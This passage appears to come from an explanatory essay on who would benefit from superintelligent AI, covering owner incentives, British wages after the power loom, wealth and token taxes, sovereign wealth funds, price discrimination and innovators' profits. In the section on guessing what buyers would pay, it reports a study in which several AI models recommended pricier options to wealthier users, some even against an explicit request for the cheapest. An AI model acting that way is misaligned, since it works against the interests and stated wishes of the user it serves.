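Ball wants no single company or small group to be able to dominate everyone else. But he doesn't want to spread power as widely as possible, because he thinks a world in which any malicious person could easily harm thousands or millions of others would be badly balanced too. Ball works for OpenAI, which makes his publishing this view notable, though the company loses little from a statement of principle until it has to give up something profitable.

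### What the pessimistic case assumes

The argument that owners will not share assumes that incentives will influence them more than norms and law do, that machines will replace soldiers and police as well as other workers, and that the owners can act together.

People in power often care about more than power and money. One of Drago's readers remarked that you generally couldn't pay a legislator $400 to kill someone who pays no taxes and doesn't vote. Rich democracies would also start from a better position than many oil states did. Many oil states were poor or badly governed before the oil money arrived, so their rulers could neglect people simply by not building schools. A government that tried to close existing schools would face opposition from parents, teachers, courts and newspapers.

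Pessimists can reply that neglecting people rarely feels like killing them. Many people who would never hurt a child buy cheap T-shirts that children may have made. A legislator could let school budgets shrink a little each year without feeling cruel. Norms and laws would probably protect people for a while, but it is much less clear that they would do so for several generations if people had no other leverage.

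Replacing soldiers with machines may be harder than replacing office workers with AI. A ruler who still depends on human soldiers has to keep them, and probably their families, reasonably content. Drago and Laine expect capable robots to arrive later than AI that can do office work. Until those robots arrive, electricians, lorry drivers and police officers could still refuse to cooperate, and people could use the time to secure a legal right to some of the profits from AI. Drago and Laine also admit that cheap drones might help rebels as well as governments. But a ruler wouldn't have to replace every soldier. If AI could monitor everyone and stop protests before they grew, a small, well-paid force might be enough.

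The owners are also rivals. Politicians and companies that compete for power often seek public support, and one generous owner could help a great many people if the others let him. To stop him, the others would have to make an agreement and keep it. But the work of Kulveit and colleagues suggests that the pessimists' case may hold without any agreement, because competition by itself can punish generosity.

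How far an owner falls behind his rivals by giving depends on how much he gives. Suppose two owners start with equal fortunes that grow by 20 percent a year, and one of them gives away 1 percent of his fortune at the end of each year. After twenty years he has about 82 percent as much as his rival, which he may not mind. If he instead gives away half of each year's growth, he ends up with less than a fifth as much. So an owner can make small gifts even when competition is fierce, but one who gave away a large share would soon fall far behind unless the law made his rivals do the same.

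## The case that taxes, shared ownership and access decide the outcome

An owner who gives away half of each year's growth falls behind rivals who keep theirs, but if the law takes half from every owner, none falls behind. Some people therefore think the law's requirements matter more than the owners' generosity. On this view, the rules in force when a superintelligence arrives would determine whether it leads to the abundance optimists expect or the neglect pessimists fear.

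The company with the cancer cure could have the same AI and the same drug in two countries but face different rules on tax, ownership and access. In the first, the founders own the whole company, pay no tax and charge whatever they like, and the drug earns them $200 billion a year. In the second, the company pays 40 percent of its profit in tax, a public fund owns half the shares, and a contract signed before the research began lets every hospital buy the drug at a fixed price. Even if the fixed price halves the profit to $100 billion, the public gets $40 billion in tax and $30 billion as a shareholder, and more patients get the drug.

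People who hold this view usually want the rules in place early. A parliament that gives a public fund half of a $10 million start-up upsets a few investors. If it waits until the company is worth $10 trillion, it has to take $5 trillion from shareholders, including some ordinary pension savers, and the owners can spend huge sums fighting the transfer. By then, citizens may also have less leverage over their government.

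### British wages after the power loom

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson give the best-known historical argument for this view in *Power and Progress* (2023). They criticise the belief that better technology makes everyone richer more or less automatically, which they call the "productivity bandwagon". According to the summary in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026), they argue that new technology brings broad prosperity only if it raises workers' marginal productivity and workers have enough bargaining power to claim a share of the gains.

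Marginal productivity is the output that one more worker would add, which can be very different from average output per worker. Suppose ten hand-weavers each make 10 metres of cloth a day. Their employer buys power looms that make 200 metres a day with two people to mind them. Output per worker rises from 10 metres to 100. But a third minder would add almost nothing, so the employer has no reason to raise pay to attract one. The two who stay can't easily demand more either, because the eight unemployed weavers would take their jobs.

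Something like this happened in Britain between about 1790 and 1830, when output per worker grew quickly but wages, adjusted for prices, stagnated. Economic historians call this Engels' Pause, after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English factory workers. It lasted most of a working life. Wages rose later, and Acemoglu and Johnson attribute much of the rise to newer technologies that needed more workers, and to unions, factory laws and a wider right to vote.

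The economic historian Robert Allen, who named the pause, gives power a much smaller role in explaining it. In his account, the new machines raised demand for capital, which made it very profitable. Owners reinvested their profits, and once they had built enough factories and machines, wages began to rise along with productivity. If he is right, workers needed time more than they needed new laws. Wages were rising before most working men could vote, which gives his account some support. But Parliament had already restricted child labour in factories in 1833, and in 1846 it voted to abolish the tariffs that kept bread expensive. Britain also spent much of the pause at war with France while its population grew fast, which would have held living standards down even without the new machines. The British case is therefore good evidence that a country can make rapid progress for decades without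 most people gaining much, but weaker evidence about what ended the pause.

Neither explanation gives much reason to expect that a superintelligence would raise wages, because both depend on employers eventually wanting more workers. If AI can do every job, owners who reinvest their profits will buy more AI instead of hiring people, and unions will have little to bargain with. People would then need income from tax-funded payments or from things they own.

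### Writing the rules in an unequal country

If rules decide the outcome, it matters who writes them. The economist Paul Krugman (2026) writes in *AI in an Age of Oligarchy* that the America of the 1950s or 1960s would probably have contained the damage from AI. Taxes were strongly progressive then, regulators enforced antitrust law, and inequality was low by historical standards. Today, by his account, wealth is far more concentrated than even in the Gilded Age of the late 19th century, and billionaires already have great influence over policy. He expects this to make the harm worse, unless AI provokes a backlash against oligarchy.

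Krugman's comparison makes the conditional view more plausible, since it suggests that the same technology can do more damage in some societies than in others. More worryingly, it also suggests that a very unequal society is the least likely to adopt the rules it needs. Pessimists could add that taxes were high and unions strong in the 1950s partly because employers and the government needed so many workers.

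Kaushik Basu, an economist at Cornell University, argues in Mint that a few extremely rich people using AI to establish a global dictatorship is a more realistic danger than AI agents turning on their creators. As a remedy, he proposes a special tax on the wealth of the super-rich, with the proceeds going to people below a certain income. He expects the tax to curb the power of the rich as well as raise money.

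Whether a wealth tax would curb the owners' power depends on the rate. Suppose a fortune grows by 20 percent a year and the government takes 3 percent of it at the end of each year. After ten years the fortune is about 4.6 times its original size, compared with 6.2 times without the tax. The tax would pay for a lot of schools, but the owner would still be far more powerful than before. To keep the fortune from growing, the government would have to take a sixth of it every year.

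### Who controls the capital

*Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) compares the main proposals for how governments could use the money they raise from AI in a world where AI and robots can do nearly all the work. It focuses on how much control each proposal would give citizens over the capital that produces the money, and leaves aside how much the state raises.

Suppose a former bus driver receives $20,000 a year under every scheme. With universal basic income, the government sends her the cash. With a sovereign wealth fund, the state owns shares and pays her from the dividends, as Alaska does, or spends the dividends on public services, as Norway does. With universal basic capital, she owns the shares herself. Trammell and Ho put philanthropy at one end of the range. At the other, they imagine citizens who own particular machines and have a device that can shut them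 down. Each scheme guards against a different failure:

| Scheme | What citizens get | What it guards against | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | gifts from the owners | a government that can't or won't tax | the owners stop giving |
| Universal basic income | cash from the government | owners who don't want to give | a later government cuts the payment, or companies move away |
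| Sovereign wealth fund | money or services from shares the state owns | companies that move abroad to avoid tax | politicians misuse the fund |
| Universal basic capital | shares in their own names | a government that stops passing on the money | people sell their shares, or companies ignore small shareholders |
| Basic capital with off switches | shares and a way to stop some of the machines | anyone who ignores citizens' legal rights | hacking, blackmail and sabotage |

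Control doesn't always increase from one row to the next. If 300 million people each own a few shares, hardly any of them will read the papers for a shareholders' meeting. A state fund with the same shares could hire experts and vote the shares as a block, so citizens might have more influence through a well-run fund than through shares of their own.

Trammell and Ho give three possible reasons why the government shouldn't just hand out cash and let people buy shares if they want them. People who are used to living on wages might save too little. Concentrated ownership might harm everyone, as pollution does, so a citizen who keeps her shares would protect her neighbours too. And the state may be able to invest for millions of people more cheaply than they could themselves, especially if private companies accept only large investors.

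Trammell and Ho admit that off switches might sound cartoonish and would be immensely risky if done badly, but they include them to show what the strongest form of control would look like. The switches would work rather like a strike. If 100,000 people could each turn off a small part of a data centre, one angry person could do little damage, but most of them acting together could shut it down. However, a criminal gang could threaten the switches' owners or hack the switches, and a company that feared a shutdown would build spare machines elsewhere.

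### Taxing an AI monopolist

*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) shows why a heavy tax on the AI company's profits might not raise enough at first, even though it might seem the simplest way to pay for any of this.

Jackson and Kanik model an economy with three kinds of workers. AI can replace the first kind, such as customer service staff and routine coders. The second kind, such as machine learning engineers, builds AI but could also work elsewhere. The third kind, such as doctors and teachers, uses AI without building it. In the model, the third group's pay rises in line with the economy, so Jackson and Kanik leave this group out when they study taxes. Nobody in the model becomes unemployed, but the wage of workers whom AI can replace falls to the price of AI that does the same job, because no firm will pay more.

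In the example Jackson and Kanik use to study a monopoly, the two remaining groups start with equal incomes. Say each earns 50, for a total of 100. AI then improves until it is four times as productive as it was when firms first found it worth buying. Their equations give these incomes before any tax:

| | Before AI | Competing AI companies | One AI company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers AI can replace | 50 | 25 | 35 |
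| Workers who build AI | 50 | 100 | 72 |
| AI company's profit | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Total | 100 | 125 | 119 |

With competition, the government can compensate the replaceable workers by taxing the builders at 25 percent. The tax brings in 25, which is what the workers lost, and leaves the builders with 75, which is 50 percent more than they started with. Compensation would never require a higher rate. If AI became sixteen times as productive as at the start, about 19 percent would be enough, because the builders' pay would have risen.

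A monopolist charges more for AI than competing sellers would, so fewer firms use it. Wages fall less for the workers AI can replace, but the whole economy is smaller. Those workers have lost about 15, which is more than the monopolist's entire profit of about 12. Jackson and Kanik find that the profit doesn't cover the loss until AI is about 5.9 times as productive as at the start. When AI is barely better than a person, the monopolist sells little of it and earns almost nothing on each sale, but every worker who competes with it already has to accept lower pay.

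So during the early years, the government would also have to tax the people who build AI. Capping the price of AI at the competitive level would be better still. If the government kept the replaceable workers at 50, the builders would get 75 under competition, while the builders and the monopolist together would get less than 69 under monopoly. Retraining wouldn't narrow the pay gap while AI is still spreading. A coder who became an AI engineer would earn more, but in this model the ratio between the two wages depends only on the technology.

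The model fits the present better than it fits a world with superintelligence. A superintelligence could presumably do the AI engineers' jobs too, so the government could no longer tax their high wages. Jackson and Kanik suggest that similar gains could then go to the owners of other scarce inputs, such as computing equipment, energy and land, whom the government could tax instead. They also assume people work just as much however heavily the government taxes their wages, and they leave open whether the hope of monopoly profits speeds up AI development. But their main warning seems sound. Governments shouldn't count on an AI company's profits to compensate the first people it harms, especially as some leading companies may not have any. In June 2026, TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants* still described OpenAI and Anthropic as loss-making.

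### Which taxes would keep working

Later on, the difficulty is choosing what to tax. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) compares many policies in an economy where production needs both physical equipment and thinking. People or AI can do the thinking, and the equipment includes computer chips and robots.

In their model, most of the income goes to whatever is scarce. A factory with a thousand robots and unlimited copies of their software, for example, can do more work only by adding robots. So if AI can do every essential task, nearly all income eventually goes to the owners of equipment, and the shares going to workers and to AI software shrink towards zero. If some essential tasks still need people, those people remain scarce and well paid, and inequality rises for a while before falling back towards its pre-AI level.

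Growiec and colleagues worry about full automation because people own very different amounts of capital, whereas everyone has one brain. They cite American Gini coefficients, which measure inequality from 0 (everyone has the same amount) to 1 (one person has everything). The coefficient is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and above 0.9 for shares in listed companies. If nearly all income came from capital, incomes would become about as unequal as ownership is now.

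In this model, universal basic capital and a basic income funded by a tax on capital both reduce inequality, under partial and full automation. But the basic income has to rise with the income from capital. If the economy grew by 20 percent a year, a fixed payment that started at 15 percent of average income would be worth about 0.4 percent after twenty years. Income from basic capital rises automatically, and basic capital is the only policy on the list that changes who owns things. If people could sell or accumulate these holdings, however, ownership would soon become concentrated again.

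The other taxes are less effective. A consumption tax works well while wages are declining, but it would miss much of the economy if AI came to use resources for purposes other than human consumption. Owners can't move land abroad to avoid tax, but all natural resources together currently earn less than 5 percent of total income. A tax on AI software can at first reduce inequality even more than a capital tax, but it later becomes almost useless because software earns so little of total income.

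Growiec and colleagues reach that last result by assuming that everything earns roughly what it contributes to production, an assumption that matters a great deal when only a few people own the AI. Copies of a superintelligence might be cheap to make, but if only one company had the right to make them, it could charge robot owners a very high price for each. Its software would then keep earning a large share of income, and a tax on that software would keep working. Growiec and colleagues also rank policies without estimating how much money any of them would raise.

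Under both models, the best tax today may be the wrong one in ten years, which makes it harder to settle everything in advance. Shared ownership adapts to such changes better than any single tax, provided that people own a broad mix of assets. A citizen who owned shares only in software companies could lose out if profits moved to companies that make chips and robots.

### Giving everyone the AI instead

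The heads of some AI companies would rather spread the technology itself. In *The Future is for Everyone*, Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, argues that people should decide for themselves what a superintelligence does for them, and that trusting an absolute power to be kind has not worked in the past. He promises everyone a personal agent that works day and night, a tutor for every subject, and tools for inventing things and starting businesses. Meta would offer free versions to billions of people and auction extra computing power.

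OpenAI makes a similar promise in *Built for broad benefit*, where Altman and Pachocki (2026) say they want to give everyone on Earth a "personal AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most cognitive work). They write that a future in which a few institutions control most of the capability and gains can't be a good one. They also want an international organisation that could help countries slow AI development when necessary.

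Leaving aside the risk of misuse, wide access could do things that taxes can't. A cheque doesn't help much if nobody is studying your son's rare disease, but an AI that can do research might find a treatment. The auction could limit this benefit. If a mother can pay $500 for the computing power to run a week of research, and a bank will pay $50,000 for the same computing power to improve its trading, the bank gets it. Zuckerberg expects the auction to direct capacity to whatever people collectively find most valuable, but bids depend on what people can pay, so rich people's wishes count for more. How much wide access helps everyone else therefore depends heavily on what the free version can do.

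Access to AI also doesn't replace a salary. A translator with a personal AI might do ten times as much work, but so could every other translator, and her customers could use their own AI instead of hiring her. The price of a translation would fall to roughly the cost of the computing power, which would help her customers but leave her without an income. Zuckerberg predicts that AI will increase employment over time. If he is right, wide access might be most of what people need, but if AI takes over most jobs, they will need money as well.

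Both companies would profit from the remedy they recommend. Meta would gain billions of users for its agents and sell them computing power, and OpenAI already sells access to its models. Neither essay offers users a vote on what the AI may do, or any protection if the company later raises the price or withdraws the service. The promises may still be sincere, because a cheap and useful product can be good for both the seller and the buyer. But wide access would leave the companies in control, and Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta. OpenAI has supported shared ownership as well as access. In April 2026 it proposed a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth, according to AP's *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership of AI* (2026).

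### How far the political proposals have got

Senator Bernie Sanders has gone furthest in turning shared ownership into a draft law. Under his *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, introduced in the U.S. Senate on 18 June 2026, every company with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI would issue new shares to the government until the government held half the company. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million, halving each existing owner's stake. The new shares would have to match each existing class, so founders with special voting shares couldn't keep control by giving the government non-voting shares. The bill covers data centres, AI chips and advanced robots as well as large AI models, so the public would own much of the equipment that Growiec and colleagues expect to earn most of the income.

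A commission of seven people would vote the shares and choose directors for the companies' boards. The president would appoint its members from lists drawn up by congressional leaders, with the Senate's consent, and no more than four could belong to the same party. With exactly half the votes, the commission could block most proposals but would need at least one other shareholder to pass its own. The directors it chose would have to promote goals such as public safety and workers' welfare, even when these goals conflicted with their company's financial interests.

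In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from his Senate office, Senator Bernie Sanders estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and could pay out 5 percent a year, starting with more than $1,000 for every American. That is $350 billion a year, or a little over $1,000 each for about 340 million people. Payments of that size would use up nearly all of the annual payout and leave almost nothing for the health care, education and housing that Sanders also hopes to fund, at least until the companies in the fund grew.

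The source of the cash is also unclear. The bill doesn't require the fund to sell shares to make its payments, but few AI companies pay dividends anywhere near 5 percent of their value, and some pay none. Sanders told AP that the public wouldn't lose money even if the AI bubble burst, which is true in the sense that the government would get the shares for nothing. But the payments would halve if the shares lost half their value. Alaska's dividend, which the bill cites as a model, fell from $3,284 a person in 2022 to $1,000 in 2025.

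Critics quoted by The Center Square think the bill would put American AI companies at a disadvantage and drive their work abroad. The American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, warns that competitors could start to coordinate if government directors with the same goals sit on every company's board. The bill forbids the commission to use its votes for such coordination, but the think tank doubts that anyone could enforce the ban. TAG24 notes that Norway's fund, which Sanders cites with approval, limits itself to 10 percent of any listed company.

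The bill is unlikely to pass. BillTrack50 (2026) lists Sanders as the bill's only sponsor and shows no action since the day he introduced it, when it was referred to the Senate Finance Committee. TAG24 gives it virtually no chance in Congress. The bill may still make a smaller public stake look moderate.

The Trump administration has shown interest in a public stake in AI companies but hasn't settled on a plan. Trump has said that government ownership could become almost a partnership with the public, according to AP. Vice President JD Vance has said that Trump supports giving Americans a stake and prefers "pre-distribution", meaning assets in advance rather than cash later, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders files bill proposing 50% public ownership of US AI firms*. Trump's officials disagree about the form, TAG24 reports, citing Semafor. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would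 put shares into "Trump accounts" for American children, which resembles universal basic capital, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick prefers a sovereign wealth fund. Trump ordered officials in February 2025 to plan such a fund, but it still didn't exist in June 2026, according to The Center Square. The government has, however, already taken stakes in mineral, semiconductor and quantum computing companies.

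Token taxes are at an earlier stage. A token is a small piece of text, often part of a word, and AI companies commonly charge by the number of tokens a model processes. Irwin and colleagues propose a percentage tax on that charge. If a customer's tokens cost $1 and the rate is 10 percent, the AI company would pay the government 10 cents. The companies that run the data centres would check the token count, because an AI company could otherwise misreport it. The tax would go to the country where the customer uses the AI, so a poor country with no AI companies could still collect it.

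The tax might not raise much at first. If Americans spent $100 billion a year on taxable AI services, a 10 percent tax would bring in $10 billion, or about $30 a person. Irwin and colleagues would also tax only final customers, to avoid discouraging investment. A company that replaced its call centre with AI would therefore pay no tax on the tokens it used, although lost jobs are one of their main reasons for wanting the tax. They present the proposal as a research agenda rather than a draft law, and they leave some problems for others to solve, including how to tax people who run a model on their own computers.

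## How much of a discovery's value its owner keeps

Taxes and public shareholdings can redistribute only what the owners of an AI collect. If rivals soon copy each discovery, prices fall, buyers get most of the value, and the owners have only modest profits to tax. If nobody can copy it, the owners might collect nearly all of the value. Optimists expect rivals to copy, and the history of innovation mostly supports this. But that history comes from markets with many competing firms, and such markets might not last if a few people own a superintelligence.

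### Selling one formula in different ways

Suppose an AI finds a formula that tells farmers when to water their fields. A hundred farms could use it, and supplying it to one more farm costs nothing. The farm that values it most would pay almost $100, the next about a dollar less, and so on down to a farm that would pay almost nothing. Economists write this as P = 100 − Q, where Q is the number of farms that buy at a price of P dollars. If every farm uses the formula, its total value to them is half of 100 × 100, or $5,000.

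If many companies can supply the formula, they undercut each other until the price reaches the cost of supplying one more farm, which is zero. The farms then keep the whole $5,000 as consumer surplus, which is a good's value to its buyers minus what they pay for it.

If a single owner charges every farm the same price P and Q farms buy, he earns P × Q, or 100Q − Q². He earns the most, $2,500, by charging $50 and selling to fifty farms. Those farms value the formula at $75 on average, so together they gain $1,250. The other fifty go without, so the $1,250 the formula would have been worth to them is lost.

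An owner who knows the most each farm would pay can earn more by charging each one that amount, such as $99, $40 or $2. All hundred farms buy, and he collects the full $5,000. Economists call this perfect price discrimination.

| | Farms that buy | Owner earns | Farms gain | Nobody gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competing suppliers | 100 | $0 | $5,000 | $0 |
| One owner, one price | 50 | $2,500 | $1,250 | $1,250 |
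| One owner, perfect price discrimination | 100 | $5,000 | $0 | $0 |

An owner who charges each farm the most it would pay (perfect price discrimination) spreads the formula as widely as competition does, but leaves the farms no better off than if nobody had discovered it. This is a problem for the optimistic argument, because an owner can sell to everyone and still keep all the gains.

In practice, sellers don't know what each buyer would pay, and they also have to stop buyers from reselling. Reselling is easy with a formula, which one farmer can read to another over the phone, and harder with a service such as access to an AI, which the owner can tie to each customer's account.

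### Guessing what each buyer would pay

Much of buyers' protection comes from sellers not knowing how much each buyer would pay, and an AI that talks to its customers every day could learn much of this. The best evidence from a real business predates today's chatbots. *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare* (Dubé and Misra, 2022) reports pricing experiments at ZipRecruiter, a recruitment website that charges employers a monthly fee. Dubé and Misra quoted random prices to new customers and used machine learning to predict how different kinds of employer would respond. They then tested the resulting prices on new customers.

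Personalised prices raised expected profit by 19 percent compared with the best single price, and lowered customers' total surplus. But more than 60 percent of customers were better off, because the employers willing to pay the most were charged the highest prices. Dubé and Misra stress that this was far from perfect price discrimination.

However, the best single price in that comparison was $327 a month, and ZipRecruiter had been charging $99. Charging everyone $327 would have raised profit by 55 percent, much more than the further gain from personalising prices. The most valuable thing the company learned from the data was that its price was too low, and it soon raised it to $249. An AI that studied a market well could probably show many owners that they too were charging too little, even if they kept a single price for all customers.

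Language models can also infer from conversation how much a buyer would pay. Alavi and Nozari (2026), in *When Agents Shop for You*, had one AI shop for headphones on behalf of an invented consumer, such as a consultant who travels a lot. The consumer's description suggested one of six spending limits, from $50 to $500, without stating it. Another AI then read the conversation with the seller and estimated the limit. For every extra $100 the consumer would pay, the estimate rose by about $100. Removing details such as the consumer's occupation from the transcript made little difference, because the shopping AI's questions and reactions still indicated the limit.

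When Alavi and Nozari instead gave the shopping AI a budget and told it to keep it secret, the estimate rose by only about $21 for every extra $100 in the budget. So a shopper may be better off giving her AI a budget than telling it about her life. The experiment had no real shoppers, though, and two real consultants may value the same headphones very differently. The estimates based on descriptions were also off by $48 on average. A seller who set prices by them would lose many sales, because a buyer walks away if the price is even slightly above her limit.

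A seller can also haggle to find out how much a buyer will pay. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) describes simulated bargaining in which the most successful AI sellers opened far above their costs and lowered their prices gradually, so different buyers paid different prices. Buyers who conceded quickly revealed how much they were willing to pay.

Your own AI assistant may not protect you from this. In *Et Tu, Brute?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models the same requests from invented users with different finances, and let the models read the users' profiles or emails. Eight systematically recommended more expensive options to wealthier users. Some models did this even when the user had asked for the cheapest option. The gap was largest with Claude Opus 4.8, averaging $198 for a flight and $284 a month for health insurance. Blocking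 the models' access to financial details removed most of the gap.

Every user faced the same prices, so this wasn't strictly price discrimination. Some rich travellers would also be glad of a better seat. But a company that supplied the assistant and took a cut of each sale would have the information and a reason to use it.

Competition limits all these methods. A farm asked to pay $90 will go to a rival who charges $10, and an AI assistant that acts in the farm's interest can find that rival in seconds. Knowledge about customers is therefore worth much more to a seller when they can't buy from anyone else.

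### What American innovators kept

Optimists most often cite Nordhaus's estimate, in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), that innovators kept about 2.2 percent of the value of innovation in the United States between 1948 and 2001. The rest went mainly to consumers as lower prices.

Nobody records the value of every invention, so Nordhaus estimated indirectly how much of that value innovators keep, a share economists call appropriability. If innovators keep much of what they create, profit margins should widen when technology improves quickly. He used government statistics for all American business outside farming to compare margins with growth in multifactor productivity, which is output relative to the labour and capital that produce it. Margins widened only a little when productivity grew faster. Across eight versions of the calculation, innovators kept between about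 6 and 10 percent of an innovation's value in its first year, and he used 7 percent as his central figure.

The share then shrinks as patents expire and competitors copy the invention or produce something better. Nordhaus couldn't estimate how fast this happens from the same data, so he assumed that profits fall by 20 percent a year, a rate consistent with how long firms keep renewing their patents. At that rate, profits halve in about three and a half years.

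A formula shows how an owner who keeps 7 percent of a discovery's value in the first year ends up with about 2 percent of its total value. Let α be the share the owner keeps at the start, λ the rate at which the profits fade, and ρ the discount rate, which makes later money count for less. Suppose a discovery permanently saves society $1 million a year.

1. Discounted to today, the saving is worth 1/ρ million dollars. With ρ at 10 percent, that is $10 million.
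2. After t years, the owner earns αe^(−λt) million dollars a year. Discounted and added up over all years, this comes to α/(ρ + λ) million dollars. With Nordhaus's figures, it is 0.07/0.30, or about $233,000.
3. Dividing the owner's total by society's gives αρ/(ρ + λ), or about 2.3 percent.

Nordhaus's 2.2 percent is also based on an economy growing at 3 percent a year. If the yearly saving in the simple formula grew at that rate, the owner's share would be about 1.8 percent. Both results are within the range of his estimates, 1.3 to 3.3 percent.

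If nobody can ever imitate the owner, λ is zero, the two ρs cancel, and the owner's share is simply α. With Nordhaus's α, that would only triple the share, to 7 percent. But an owner who faces no imitators could probably also charge more from the start. In the farm example, the owner took half of the formula's potential value with a single price and all of it with perfect price discrimination. The formula gives these total shares at a discount rate of 10 percent:

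| Share kept at the start | Profits fade at 20% a year | Profits fade at 5% a year | Profits never fade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 2.3% | 4.7% | 7% |
| 50% | 16.7% | 33.3% | 50% |
| 100% | 33.3% | 66.7% | 100% |

Even an owner who captures all of a discovery's value at first ends up with only a third of it if imitators arrive at the speed Nordhaus assumed. Someone who cares more about future generations might use a discount rate of 3 percent instead of 10, which would lower the top left figure to 0.9 percent, because most of the public's gains come after the owner's profits have faded. If the profits never fade, the discount rate doesn't affect the owner's share.

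The 2.2 percent includes only profit above the normal return on an investment, so a company that spends $1 billion on research and earns it back with an ordinary return counts as having kept nothing. The estimate also covers improvements that nobody owned, such as better weather forecasts, and American firms' use of foreign inventions. It is an average, and Nordhaus notes that drug companies seem to capture a substantial fraction of the value of new products, while farmers made little extra profit from decades of rapid progress. *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (Nordhaus, 2005), a revised version, added estimates for major industries and reached the same overall conclusion.

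Nordhaus used his estimate to argue that investors had been far too optimistic about internet companies in the late 1990s. If those companies had kept about 7 percent of the gains from their faster progress, their market value should have risen by roughly $410 billion. It actually rose by about $5.8 trillion, which would have made sense only if the companies could keep most of the gains for a long time. He thought they couldn't, because information is expensive to produce but cheap to copy. Investors who value Anthropic at $1.5 trillion may be repeating that mistake, or they may expect AI to be harder to copy than internet businesses were.

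The owners of a superintelligence could keep more of a discovery's value than past innovators did, because a company can sell an AI's answers without handing over the AI, whereas anyone who bought an encyclopedia could read and summarise it. But AI may also make imitation faster, since a rival's AI could study a new product and design a substitute within days. Nordhaus's estimate shows how little innovators keep when many other firms can copy them, so it can't settle which effect will be stronger.

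### What generative AI is worth to its users

So far, people who use AI seem to be getting a lot of value for very little money. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) asked American users whether they would give up all tools such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude for a month in return for a payment. Each person saw one randomly chosen sum between $1 and $500. The share who refused each sum shows how much people value the tools, just as sales at different prices show how much they value a product.

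| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Average value per user per month | $98 | $124.50 |
| Median value per user per month | $3.39 | $11.48 |
| American users | 98.8 million | 115.3 million |
| Consumer surplus per year | $116 billion | $172 billion |

The paper also gives $2.27 as the 2025 median in two places. The yearly surplus is the average monthly value per user times the number of users times twelve. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* reports that a later survey put the surplus at $183 billion in July 2026. The increase since March came from new users, while the average value per user fell slightly.

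The average is more than ten times the median because a minority of users value the tools very highly. Imagine ten users who would want $1, $2, $4, $8, $11, $12, $80, $230, $400 and $500 to give them up for a month. The median is $11.50 and the average is about $125, close to the real figures, and the top three users account for about 90 percent of the total. In the March survey, 12 percent of respondents refused even $500. Brynjolfsson and colleagues counted no value above $500, so the true average may be higher. If every user placed the median value on these tools, the yearly surplus would be about $16 billion instead of $172 billion.

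Nobody in the survey had to go through with the deal, and people may answer differently when the money is real. The estimate also leaves out any benefits from faster science and the harm to people who lose work to AI.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare the surplus with the developers' estimated worldwide revenue from consumers in 2025, $14.2 billion, and conclude that users capture most of the gains. In an earlier estimate, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025), two of the same researchers compared a surplus of $97 billion in 2024 with about $7 billion of American revenue at four large companies. The conclusion is probably right for now, but the size of the gap is weak evidence of how the value is divided, because surplus and revenue measure different things.

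The owner keeps only the revenue left after costs. A company that takes in $14 billion and spends $20 billion on chips and staff has kept nothing. Nor could the owner simply collect the surplus, because some users can't pay as much as AI is worth to them. A student might turn down $200 to give up AI for a month and still not have $200 to pay for it. The surplus and revenue figures also cover different uses. Almost half the users in the March survey used AI at work, but the $14.2 billion leaves out what businesses pay.

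The survey also asked people to imagine losing every AI tool at once. Respondents used 2.6 of them on average, and someone who lost only ChatGPT could switch to Gemini and lose little. No single developer can therefore charge anything like $124.50 a month to everyone who values AI that highly. A company that owned all the tools could charge far more, so the survey's measure of how much users gain today also indicates how much they could lose to a monopolist.

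### Falling prices and rising revenue

Developers have been undercutting each other. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found that the lowest price of reaching a given score on tests of science, mathematics and programming fell by a factor of five to ten each year between April 2024 and November 2025. A job that cost $100 would have cost $10 to $20 a year later.

They attribute the largest part of the fall in prices, about a factor of three each year, to more efficient software, and some of the rest to cheaper chips. Competition seems to have contributed too. Prices fell somewhat faster for closed models, which only their developers can offer, than for open-weight models, whose published parameters let anyone with enough computing power run them. Companies that run the same open model already compete for customers, so they have little profit to give up. The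 faster fall for closed models therefore suggests that their developers' margins were shrinking.

But over the same period, the cost of running the newest models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year, because they were larger and did much more work before answering. A newer index, *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), does not establish whether the quality-adjusted price of a completed task rose or fell, partly because most of its observations combine old prices with later measurements of how much text each model produces. The price of a fixed level of ability has clearly fallen, so people can get last year's best AI for very little, but nobody has shown that the typical customer's bill has fallen.

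Open models limit what developers can charge for anything but their newest work. Since January 2026, the best open models have been about four months behind the best closed ones on average, according to Epoch AI's overall index of capabilities. That lag was roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag varies by skill and isn't obviously shrinking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag of about three months in October 2025, and a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity a year later.

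A free substitute that is only four months old has so far not ruined the business of selling AI. In August 2026, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues wrote in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that the open models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding and other tasks behind Anthropic's growth. Anthropic's revenue was still running at more than $65 billion a year. Many customers evidently pay extra for the newest model, perhaps because a small improvement matters a lot when the AI is writing software that has to work. Some may just not have switched yet.

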